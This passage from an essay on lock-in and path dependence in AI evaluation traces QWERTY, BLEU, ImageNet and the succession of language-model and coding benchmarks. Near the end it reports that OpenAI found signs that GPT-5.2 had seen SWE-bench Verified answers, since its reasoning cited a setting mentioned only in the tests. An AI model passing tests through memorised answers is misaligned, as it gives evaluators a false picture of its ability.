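- Economies of scale: the more typists knew QWERTY, the cheaper it was for an office to use QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it.
- Investments that were hard to reverse: a typist could not easily unlearn a layout.

The third condition led manufacturers to adapt to trained typists, because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but the typists could not change their habits. Similarly, the designer of a new AI test might use multiple-choice questions so that other teams can run it with their existing software, even if another format would measure the ability better.

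David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that the system was wrong came largely from tests of the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He reported US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He argued that private employers held back because a retrained typist could take the new skill to another company. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Navy's figure, because if retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would profit even from typists who left after a month.

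### When nobody wants to move first

People kept using QWERTY keyboards partly because others did. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked when this could trap a whole industry in an inferior standard. They found that it can happen when information is incomplete, an outcome they called excess inertia, but not when all the companies have the same preferences and complete information.

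Laboratories can stay with a weaker test because they don't know whether others would switch. In a simple example, two laboratories use an old test that is worth 6 to each of them. A new test would be worth 10 to each if both adopted it, but only 2 to a laboratory that adopted it alone. If each knows that the other would gain too, one can switch first and be confident that the other will follow. But if each privately wants the new test and thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will follow, switching first is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on average. That is less than 6, so both keep the old test, although both would be better off if they switched together.

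The laboratories might move off the weaker method by talking to each other, if each can convince the other that it intends to switch. Such coordination is somewhat easier in AI evaluation, because agreement among only a few large developers would give many others a reason to follow.

Farrell and Saloner's next paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), deals with switches that have to be gradual. The first people to switch lose the most, because for a while they are incompatible with almost everyone. A developer that dropped a familiar benchmark would at first have few rivals' scores to compare with its own. However, an industry can also switch too readily, which Farrell and Saloner called excess momentum, because those who leave an old standard don't bear the harm to those still using it. If the largest developers suddenly abandoned a benchmark, a small university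 team could be left with years of results that nobody wanted to compare with.

### How common is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis became the best-known critics of these ideas. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995), they argue that economists use "path dependence", the influence of past choices on later ones, for three different situations:

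1. An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, such as the choice between two equally good video formats.
2. People make the best choice they can with what they know, and later find that another would have been better.
3. People make or keep a worse choice although a better one is known, feasible and worth its cost.

Only the third involves a loss that people could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but find the third very hard to establish in theory or in practice. Staying with an old method is not a mistake if the drawbacks of switching would outweigh the benefits.

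Liebowitz and Margolis also question the assumptions behind Arthur's results. In one of his examples, everyone has the same tastes, and the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster as more people use it. Arthur says that the first adopter will choose A and everyone else will follow. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if each adopter's payoff depends on the final number of users, and people can see that B is better with more than 30 users, they will choose B whenever they expect more than 30. On their assumptions, everyone choosing B would be stable, but so would everyone choosing A, because nobody wants to be the only user of B and knowing that B is better doesn't by itself tell people what others will choose.

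Ownership offers a stronger remedy, because someone who owns the better technology can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with two towns that become more attractive as companies move in. If the payoffs match those in Arthur's example and 100 companies eventually come, a landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them. A landowner in town B, the better town, could spend up to 2,090 and so outbid the landowner in A.

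Their main historical case is the contest between two video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax. Economists had often repeated the claim that VHS won even though Betamax was better. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for about two years, but its small cassette limited the recording time. VHS used a larger cassette, and in the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Apart from recording time, the two formats were almost equal. In terms of Arthur's model, Betamax was ahead but not yet locked in, so VHS could overtake it by offering a feature that buyers valued.

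Other evidence favours the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes 2009 laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But a laboratory market can hardly reproduce skills or records that people have spent years building up. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) found that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, efficiently solved the problems users faced in each place. If so, QWERTY was not an accident, but it may have remained in use after those problems disappeared.

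The historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David replied in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that markets correct their failures and then treats the lack of a correction as proof that there was no failure. A change can also benefit everyone together without being profitable for the first company to try it.

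David also thought the sceptics should have to show that the outcome was efficient, because economic theory gives no general reason to expect the best technology to win when each user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next. He added that a fair accounting would include everything people had spent over the years on working around a poor standard. His example was the millennium bug, caused by older software storing years as two digits, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix. In AI evaluation, the accounting might include the hours researchers spend correcting for a flawed scoring rule they would rather replace.

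David is right that a format's popularity is weak evidence of its quality when users have strong reasons to copy each other. But that doesn't show the popular format is bad. Anyone who claims that evaluators are stuck with a weak format still has to show that a better one exists and is worth switching to. David argued in an earlier reply, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (David, 1997), that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

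The critics' findings may not carry over to AI evaluation, which is only partly a market. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior options, but wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Public benchmarks are free to use, so their creators usually have no future income from which to pay early users. A company that runs a leaderboard might have such income, and a government or charity could pay early users without needing a profit.

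### What raises r in AI evaluation

A tester can't look up r for an AI benchmark, but several features of the field would tend to raise it. One is the need to compare models. If a developer reports a score of 71% on a test that nobody else has run, readers learn little about how its model ranks. The score becomes more useful with each rival model tested the same way. A laboratory that switches to another test must either give up the comparison with old results or rerun the old models, which may be impossible if their developers have withdrawn them.

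Ready-made code also helps the leading method. A team can run a popular test in an afternoon if someone has already written the harness, and heavy use tends to expose faults that others can then fix. But a package such as Inspect, which can run several formats, makes it easier to switch between them.

Reviewers' expectations can also raise r. A researcher who thinks reviewers will ask for results on a well-known benchmark has reason to include it, even if only a few reviewers would have asked. Each new paper that reports the benchmark then makes it look more necessary to the next researcher, which is the self-fulfilling expectation that Arthur described.

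If leaks of test questions into training data harmed every tester, r could turn negative for popular tests, meaning that each new user would make a test less attractive to the next, and people would move to less familiar ones. However, a developer whose model scores higher because of leaked questions has little reason to switch. The leaks harm buyers and governments more, but developers make much of the choice about which tests to use.

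Two other features of the field weaken lock-in. Developers choose their tests again with every new model, whereas the adopters in Arthur's model choose only once. Old scores also lose value when a benchmark saturates, which may make it easier for the field to abandon a particular set of tasks. Saturation gives testers less reason to abandon the format, since they can write harder questions of the same kind and keep their code, skills and reviewers' approval.

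### Reporting on several benchmarks at once

Arthur counts two technologies as competitors only if adopting one tends to displace the other. AI developers often avoid choosing between tests by reporting results from many of them for the same model. Economists call this practice multi-homing, and *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists it, along with converters, among the ways to make products work together. Testers could build a converter between two tests by running the same group of old models on both and estimating how scores on one relate to scores on the other.

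Multi-homing, or running both formats, can weaken lock-in in the worked example. Suppose a type S tester runs both, and so gets the full 16 that B is worth to them as well as comparability with everyone who uses A. If running the second test reduces the total value by c, running both is worth 16 + r × (users of A) − c, leaving aside any comparability with other users of B. Using A alone is worth 4 + r × (users of A). The tester will therefore keep running B as long as c is below 12, however many people use A. Format A might then appear in every report while B remains in use.

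If c is above 12, type S testers will drop B once A is far enough ahead, as in Arthur's original model. Reporting on several benchmarks therefore protects against lock-in well only when tests are cheap. More realistic formats, such as agent tasks and human uplift trials, often cost more, so testers on a fixed budget are more likely to drop them.

Testers can save money by running the second test on fewer tasks, but the result is less precise. If the tax office had tested its model on 25 faults instead of 100 and the model had again scored 64%, the 95% interval would have run from about 45% to 83%. A test this small might keep a format in use and give other teams something to compare with, but the office could not use it to determine whether the model had really passed the 60% bar.

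## Metrics and datasets that dominated before large language models

Arthur's model shows how a weaker method could win and stay in use, but not how often this happens. Speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition provide some evidence, since researchers in each field relied on one way of testing for a decade or more before large language models arrived.

### The common task method

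*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes early AI research as rival schools that couldn't settle their arguments because they disagreed about what made a theory good. For decades the US defence research agency, DARPA, gave leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. By the late 1980s the results had disappointed funders, and much of the money had gone.

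Speech recognition already had a poor reputation in 1969, when John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to find out what the agency was getting for its money. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings their programs had never processed. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Researchers came to call this the common task method or framework.

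Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, held the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program based on explicit rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. BBN's model narrowly won, to everyone's surprise; linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model won easily.

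The scoring rule was crude because it penalised a wrong "the" as heavily as a wrong name. Even so, it settled a question that years of argument had not. The first shared test therefore helped an unfashionable idea rather than suppressing it. But teams were judged only on accuracy, so the rule-based program got no credit for any other strength, such as being easier to explain.

Researchers in other fields copied the method. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha made datasets easier to share by putting several online. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts that such benchmarks came to have: a prediction problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric and a public leaderboard. Conferences began to run contests without DARPA. Koch and Peterson report that a paper eventually needed a record score to get into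 the main machine learning conferences, although a record alone was not enough.

### How BLEU scores a translation

Unlike a recording, which has one correct transcript, a sentence has many good translations. Human judges can allow for this, but they are slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed a substitute called BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which measures how much of a program's output also appears in a human translation.

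BLEU compares a program's translation with a human translation by looking at runs of one to four words. For example, the program might write "the committee dismissed the plan on Tuesday morning" where the human wrote "the committee rejected the plan on Tuesday morning".

- Single words: 7 of the program's 8 appear in the human translation.
- Pairs of neighbouring words: 5 of 7 appear.
- Runs of three words: 3 of 6 appear.
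- Runs of four words: 2 of 5 appear.

If p₁ to p₄ are these four fractions, the score is:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the human translation and c the number in the output. In the example, B is 1 and the four fractions multiply to 0.125, whose fourth root is 0.59, usually written as 59. A word or run is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the human translation, so a program can't raise its score by repeating "the".

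The same calculation gives some odd results for other outputs.

| Program's output | Fault | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| the committee dismissed the plan on Tuesday morning | None | 59 |
| the committee approved the plan on Tuesday morning | Reverses the meaning | 59 |
| on Tuesday morning the committee rejected the plan | None | 69 |
| the committee rejected the plan | Omits the time | 55 |
| the panel turned the proposal down on Tuesday morning | None | 0 |

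The last output scores 0 because none of its four-word runs match, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The fourth output loses points only through the length penalty. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) points out that BLEU has no explicit penalty for omitting words from the human translation.

In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set, so many of these errors average out. BLEU's designers also intended researchers to use several human translations of each sentence, which would give "panel" and "proposal" a better chance of matching. But *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that researchers had mostly used only one in the preceding years.

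Averaging doesn't help if the errors favour one kind of system. Mathur and colleagues mention that BLEU agreed poorly with human judges on translation between English and German in most years from 2006 to 2012. A possible reason is that strong rule-based systems tended to get low BLEU scores even though people rated them more highly than statistical systems. Statistical systems built their output from phrases in human translations, so they probably matched the expected wording more often. By 2016 human judges also preferred the statistical systems in most cases. Low BLEU scores may have contributed to this by driving researchers away from rule-based translation, though it might have fallen behind anyway.

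### Why researchers kept using BLEU

Researchers at first had good reasons to use BLEU. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) explains that automatic metrics let researchers see quickly whether a change had helped, and compare systems from different groups with little effort. Researchers could also tune a system automatically to raise its score. Human evaluation took far more work. For a 2019 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), organisers typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings per system where enough raters were available.

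Those advantages don't explain why researchers preferred BLEU to other automatic metrics. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) audited 769 papers that compared translation systems, published from 2010 to 2020 at the main computational linguistics conferences. Of these papers, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human evaluation. The share using BLEU alone reached 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

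Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics. Outside the papers that proposed them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences, and only two appeared in more than two papers. These figures alone don't prove that BLEU suppressed better metrics, because most of the new metrics were entries in WMT's annual metrics contest, and most inventions in any field are never widely adopted.

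The metric chrF, published in 2015, compares runs of letters instead of words, so a program that writes "rejects" where a person wrote "rejected" gets partial credit. It takes as little computation as BLEU, and its scores are easier to reproduce because they don't depend on how the software splits text into words. They also matched human judgments more closely. In a 2020 Japanese-to-English translation contest, the system NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT, but Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored slightly higher on chrF and was rated higher by the human judges.

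Mathur and colleagues checked how often such errors occur, using 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest.

| Difference in BLEU | What human judges found |
|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | One system was significantly better in about half the pairs |
| Significant, but under 3 points | No significant difference in more than half the pairs |
| 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs |

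Most published papers reported gains of 1 or 2 BLEU points, which human judges would have confirmed only about half the time. Mathur and colleagues recommended replacing BLEU with chrF, or with YiSi-1 or ESIM, which use neural language models to compare meanings. All three made fewer errors than BLEU, but more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics they compared, so switching would have solved only part of the problem. They concluded that human evaluation must remain the final standard.

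Outliers could also hide BLEU's weakness. In the English-to-German contest, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 0.97 across all 22 systems, almost as high as YiSi-1's 0.99. But two of the systems were outliers, and nearly any metric can tell a terrible translation system from a good one. Without those two, the correlations fell to 0.81 for BLEU and 0.92 for YiSi-1.

### Whether BLEU was a case of lock-in

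Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers kept using BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier work and felt they knew what a BLEU point meant. Some reviewers also insisted on it. In 2017, one reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only a rival metric, METEOR. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier papers to compare with their own, which hardly any did before 2015.

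But many of the BLEU scores that papers copied from earlier work weren't comparable. Marie and colleagues scored one system's output after preparing the text in several common ways. It got 25.5 in its original form, 26.9 in lower case and 27.8 when they split words and punctuation more aggressively. That 2.3-point range is wider than the gain most papers claimed. In 2018 Matt Post released SacreBLEU, a tool that fixes these settings, but most researchers still weren't using it by 2020. Researchers had passed over better metrics to keep their scores comparable, but the scores were only partly comparable because the field hadn't standardised how to compute BLEU.

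Liebowitz and Margolis would call this harmful lock-in only if a better method was known, feasible and worth switching to. ChrF was known and feasible, and SacreBLEU could calculate it alongside BLEU with little extra effort. By this test, the evidence of lock-in is stronger for BLEU in the late 2010s than for the QWERTY keyboard. Nobody has measured the harm, though researchers probably dropped some good ideas because BLEU showed no gain.

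BLEU's history also weakens the argument that running two tests protects against lock-in when both are easy to run. Adding a second metric took almost no extra work, yet three-quarters of the papers relied on BLEU alone. In the earlier worked example, a tester who runs the better test gets its full value. A translation researcher who added chrF got much less, because a more accurate score mostly benefited readers, and few of them asked for one. Researchers may not adopt even an easy alternative unless reviewers or funders demand it.

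Learned metrics became more common after 2020. The best known is COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, and many papers now report it alongside or instead of BLEU. The 2022 report on WMT's metrics contest had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. The audit by Marie and colleagues ends in 2020, so it doesn't measure how far practice has changed since then.

The contest probably helped to end BLEU's long dominance. It had tested metrics against human ratings every year since 2007, and other metrics beat BLEU every time. Most researchers didn't change their habits for over a decade, but the contest meant that tested replacements were ready. Researchers could also add COMET and keep reporting BLEU, so they could still compare their results with older work.

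### How concentrated the rest of the field was

Other fields besides translation also relied on a single number. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) analysed 3,867 papers with results on 2,298 datasets in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*. For 77.2% of the datasets, they found only one kind of metric. The most common metric was accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, which was used for 38% of the datasets. Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95 of 100 medical scans are healthy, a program that calls every scan healthy scores 95% and misses every illness. Yet for 83.1% of the datasets with accuracy scores, they found no other metric.

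They used data from Papers With Code, a website where people entered results from papers into leaderboards. Contributors may have left out a paper's secondary metrics, so the figures may overstate the problem. However, BLEU was the only metric in 80.2% of cases in their data, which is close to what Marie and colleagues found by reading the papers themselves.

Researchers also concentrated on a few datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every dataset gets equal use and approaches 1 if one dataset gets all of it. AIhub's interview with Koch, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), reproduces the paper's graphs of concentration over time. A few prominent organisations had created a large share of the widely used datasets, and the imbalance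 grew. Language research was an exception and produced more new datasets than other areas.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) also used Papers With Code, following 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more different dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. Across language datasets from all years, the top 10% appeared in as many papers as the rest, but the 2018 figure is fairer because older datasets had had longer to gather users.

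Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by how the scores changed over time. About 43% rose steadily, 35% levelled off early, and 22% barely moved for a while and then jumped. A funder who gave up on a benchmark because scores had stalled could therefore have missed a later jump. The sample leaves out little-used benchmarks, because each history needed at least five results over at least a year. The method treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a solved benchmark from one that researchers lost interest in.

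Concentration on a few popular benchmarks isn't evidence of lock-in. Nobody has shown that the neglected benchmarks were better, whereas rival metrics outperformed BLEU in direct comparisons. Teams also need some shared benchmarks to compare their results.

### ImageNet and deep learning

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, provides the best evidence that a shared benchmark can help a neglected idea. Its annual contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used about 1.3 million images. In the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, which were slow and hard to train. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below its nearest rival's.

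Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical to a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, except that it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Its creators could train it because they used graphics chips made for video games. Sceptics found the result hard to dismiss because every team had the same images and scoring rule. In the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, researchers had often promoted their ideas with small demonstrations they designed themselves.

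In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma and needed striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. He thinks the shift might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls deep learning a triumph for benchmarking, but accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that they reinforce biases and favour large companies.

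Besides serving as a test, ImageNet gave researchers far more labelled training images than they had ever had. A similar dataset without a contest might have produced an equally good network, though the result would probably have persuaded fewer people. The data and graphics chips made the gain possible, and the contest mainly made it visible and credible.

In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the datasets named in more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022, although the total number of papers in their sample grew by half over the next two years.

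### Whether benchmarks created a monoculture

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking made AI research both fast and narrow. They describe the field as a monoculture that pursues one approach, larger and larger neural networks, and judges it by one value, predictive accuracy. In their account, once journals and conferences reward record scores, a researcher's safest choice is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the record. After 2012 that method was deep learning, which improved reliably with more data and computing power. Large technology companies had plenty of both, so they came to lead the field and had little reason to explore alternatives.

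The evidence includes 45 interviews, archives and a keyword analysis of 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number of publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The number on the main alternatives, such as support vector machines and Bayesian methods, stayed about the same, so their share shrank as the field grew.

But researchers may have left the alternatives because neural networks worked better, so this decline doesn't show that they left too early. Benchmarks had also been common for 25 years before 2012 without producing a monoculture. Koch and Peterson explain that reviewers in those years cared about theory and simplicity as well as accuracy, and that limited data and computing power kept several methods competitive. Benchmarking was therefore at most one cause among several. Isolating its effect would require a comparable field with the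 same computers and data but no leaderboards.

Most of this argument concerns methods for building AI, but one example concerns testing. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy changes with the number of training examples. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. Unlike a table of final scores, a learning curve can show the advantage of a program that learns from little data, and whether a program is still improving as the data grows.

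### The benchmark lottery

In 2021, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues named another problem the "benchmark lottery". As *Position: Ideas Should Be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) summarises it, which method looks best often depends more on the test set than on the method itself.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 |
| Method B | 74 | 75 | 63 | 70.7 |

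Method B has the higher average across all three tests, and also across tests 2 and 3. But if the field had adopted only tests 1 and 2, A would have won by 75 to 74.5, and with only tests 1 and 3, A would have won by 70 to 68.5.

A lucky win matters more if researchers go on to write software for the winning method and learn how to tune it. The choice of tests would then act like one of the small events in Arthur's model. Using more tests reduces the role of luck, but an average score can still hide that each method is better at different things. A large enough difference in quality also outweighs luck in the choice of tests, as AlexNet's margin did.

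### Ideas whose value appears later

*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that review based on benchmarks can eliminate ideas before anyone knows what they are good for. It borrows the term exaptation from biology, where it means that a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. For example, some jaw bones of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. An idea can be reused in this way only if it survives the years in which it looks uncompetitive.

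They give several examples from AI:

- Researchers tried neural machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until neural ones became competitive around 2014.
- Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, in 1997. Few researchers cited it for years, but it later powered voice assistants.
- In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to detect the fakes. They didn't claim better images than existing methods produced. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited in machine learning.

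All of these ideas survived, so they can't show how many others were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove useful. The examples also have other explanations. Neural translation needed data and computing power that researchers in 1997 lacked, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed its success. The low scores accurately measured what the early systems could do, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as a measure of what the idea could do with better computers.

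Lotfi and colleagues think the danger is greater for research on whether AI is safe or aligned with human values. Whether a photograph contains a bird has a definite answer, but people must first agree on what counts as safe. BLEU's history supports part of this concern, because researchers could discover its errors only by comparing it with human ratings. If they adopt a safety metric before they have a similar standard to compare it with, they may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

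They also argue that protecting unfashionable work is worth the risk, because if they are wrong the only harm is some inefficiency. AI's history suggests that the harm can be greater. Before 1987 the field had generous funding and many approaches but no shared way to judge them, and it lost much of that funding when promised results didn't appear.

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have conferences score papers under several rules. One rule might reward novelty and another benchmark results, and a conference would accept the best papers under each. Unproven work would get support for a limited time, and someone would track what became of it. This tracking could supply the missing evidence on whether conferences that look only at scores reject valuable work. They would be shown to do so if papers accepted only for their novelty proved as useful ten years later as those accepted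 for their scores.

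## How language model benchmarks are adopted and replaced

Researchers relied on BLEU to measure translation quality for nearly twenty years, but well-known tests of language models rarely distinguish between the leading models for more than about three years, because scores approach the maximum or someone finds serious faults in the questions. Lock-in can persist despite this turnover, since researchers can replace the questions every year and still ask and score them in the same way.

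### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

Five benchmarks succeeded one another as prominent tests of what language models understand or know.

| Benchmark | Launched | Early leading score | Later high score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 66.5 | 88.4 (July 2019) | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 (January 2021) | 89.8 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 90.1% (December 2023) | 89.8% (estimate for experts) |
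| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 91.9% (November 2025) | 65% (experts) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 37.5% (November 2025) | Not measured |

GPQA's model scores are for its hardest 198 questions, while its human score is for all 448. The later scores in the last two rows are Google's figures for its Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have probably done better.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine existing datasets, which they chose because researchers already considered them challenging. One task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and another is to decide whether one sentence follows from a second. Researchers uploaded their systems' answers to a website, which ranked the systems by their average score across the nine tasks. Each task had equal weight, although one had 146 test items and another about 391,000.

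By July 2019 the best system had passed the estimated score of non-expert people on GLUE. The benchmark was no longer a useful measure of progress, so *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder replacement. Systems still lacked general language understanding. On a separate set of sentences that tested particular points of grammar, logic and knowledge, they scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On some of these points the systems did no better than chance.

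SuperGLUE kept GLUE's leaderboard, its averaging and two of its tasks. Wang and colleagues invited proposals for new tasks and received about 30. They wanted simple inputs and outputs, and required an automatic score that agreed well with human judgement. The scoring requirement ruled out some tasks in which a system writes text, because metrics such as BLEU were too unreliable. The existing format therefore helped determine which language skills the new benchmark could cover. Wang and colleagues expected the gap between systems and people to be hard to close, but Microsoft's DeBERTa model closed it within 20 months.

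MMLU tested knowledge in 57 subjects. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), university students collected its multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Experts forecast in 2021 that the best score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the Chinchilla model had scored 67.6% by March 2022. By December 2023, the best scores were around 90%.

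By then, many of the questions had probably appeared in models' training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 worked out hidden MMLU answers in 57% of cases, well above chance.

The overall score on a benchmark such as MMLU also depends heavily on how its subjects are weighted. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 90% of the law questions and 60% of the chemistry questions right, while model B gets 70% and 90%. If every question counts equally, A scores higher, by 86% to 73%. If each subject counts equally, B scores higher, by 80% to 75%. Neither weighting is correct for measuring general ability.

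GPQA's designers wanted questions that people couldn't answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes online. The hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. The paper still describes this subset as useful for distinguishing the leading models, but its small size limits how well it can do so. At a score of 92%, the 95% margin of error is nearly 4 points either way, about half the distance to a perfect score.

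The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and the data company Scale AI organised the next exam, which was much broader. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Wohnig and colleagues object to how the organisers selected the questions, saying they kept only those that five chosen models had all failed.

This kind of selection can make equally good models look very different. Suppose two models can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and their successes are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions that the first model fails, the first will score 0% and the second will score 50%. The low scores at launch are therefore weak evidence of how hard the exam was. A later model may also lead partly because it was not one of the five models used in the selection.

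### From HumanEval to SWE-bench Pro

Tests of programming changed even faster.

| Benchmark | Launched | Early leading score | Later high score | Main reason for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8% | 92.0% (June 2024) | Scores near the maximum |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2.0% | 20% (August 2024) | Vague tasks and unfair tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 80.9% (by February 2026) | Unfair tests and leaked answers |
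| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% (after eight months) | About 30% of tasks broken |

OpenAI's HumanEval consists of 164 short Python programming exercises. A program runs the model's code and checks the results. OpenAI reported the first score in the table, for its Codex model, and Anthropic reported the later one, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

SWE-bench tasks are closer to a programmer's job. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes from a problem that programmers fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the original problem report and the code from before the fix. Its repair must pass tests that the old code fails and tests that check whether other features still work. The model can't see the tests.

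Some of the issue reports in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software, were too vague to act on, and some of its tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it released 500 of the sounder ones as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they launched a leading model.

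### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check whether three faults have been repaired, although the description mentions only one.

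The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real improvement. A score above 84% would partly reflect lucky guesses or earlier exposure to the answers.

OpenAI found signs of such exposure in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, the model referred to a setting that the tests required but the report did not mention, and it correctly gave the later software version that introduced the setting.

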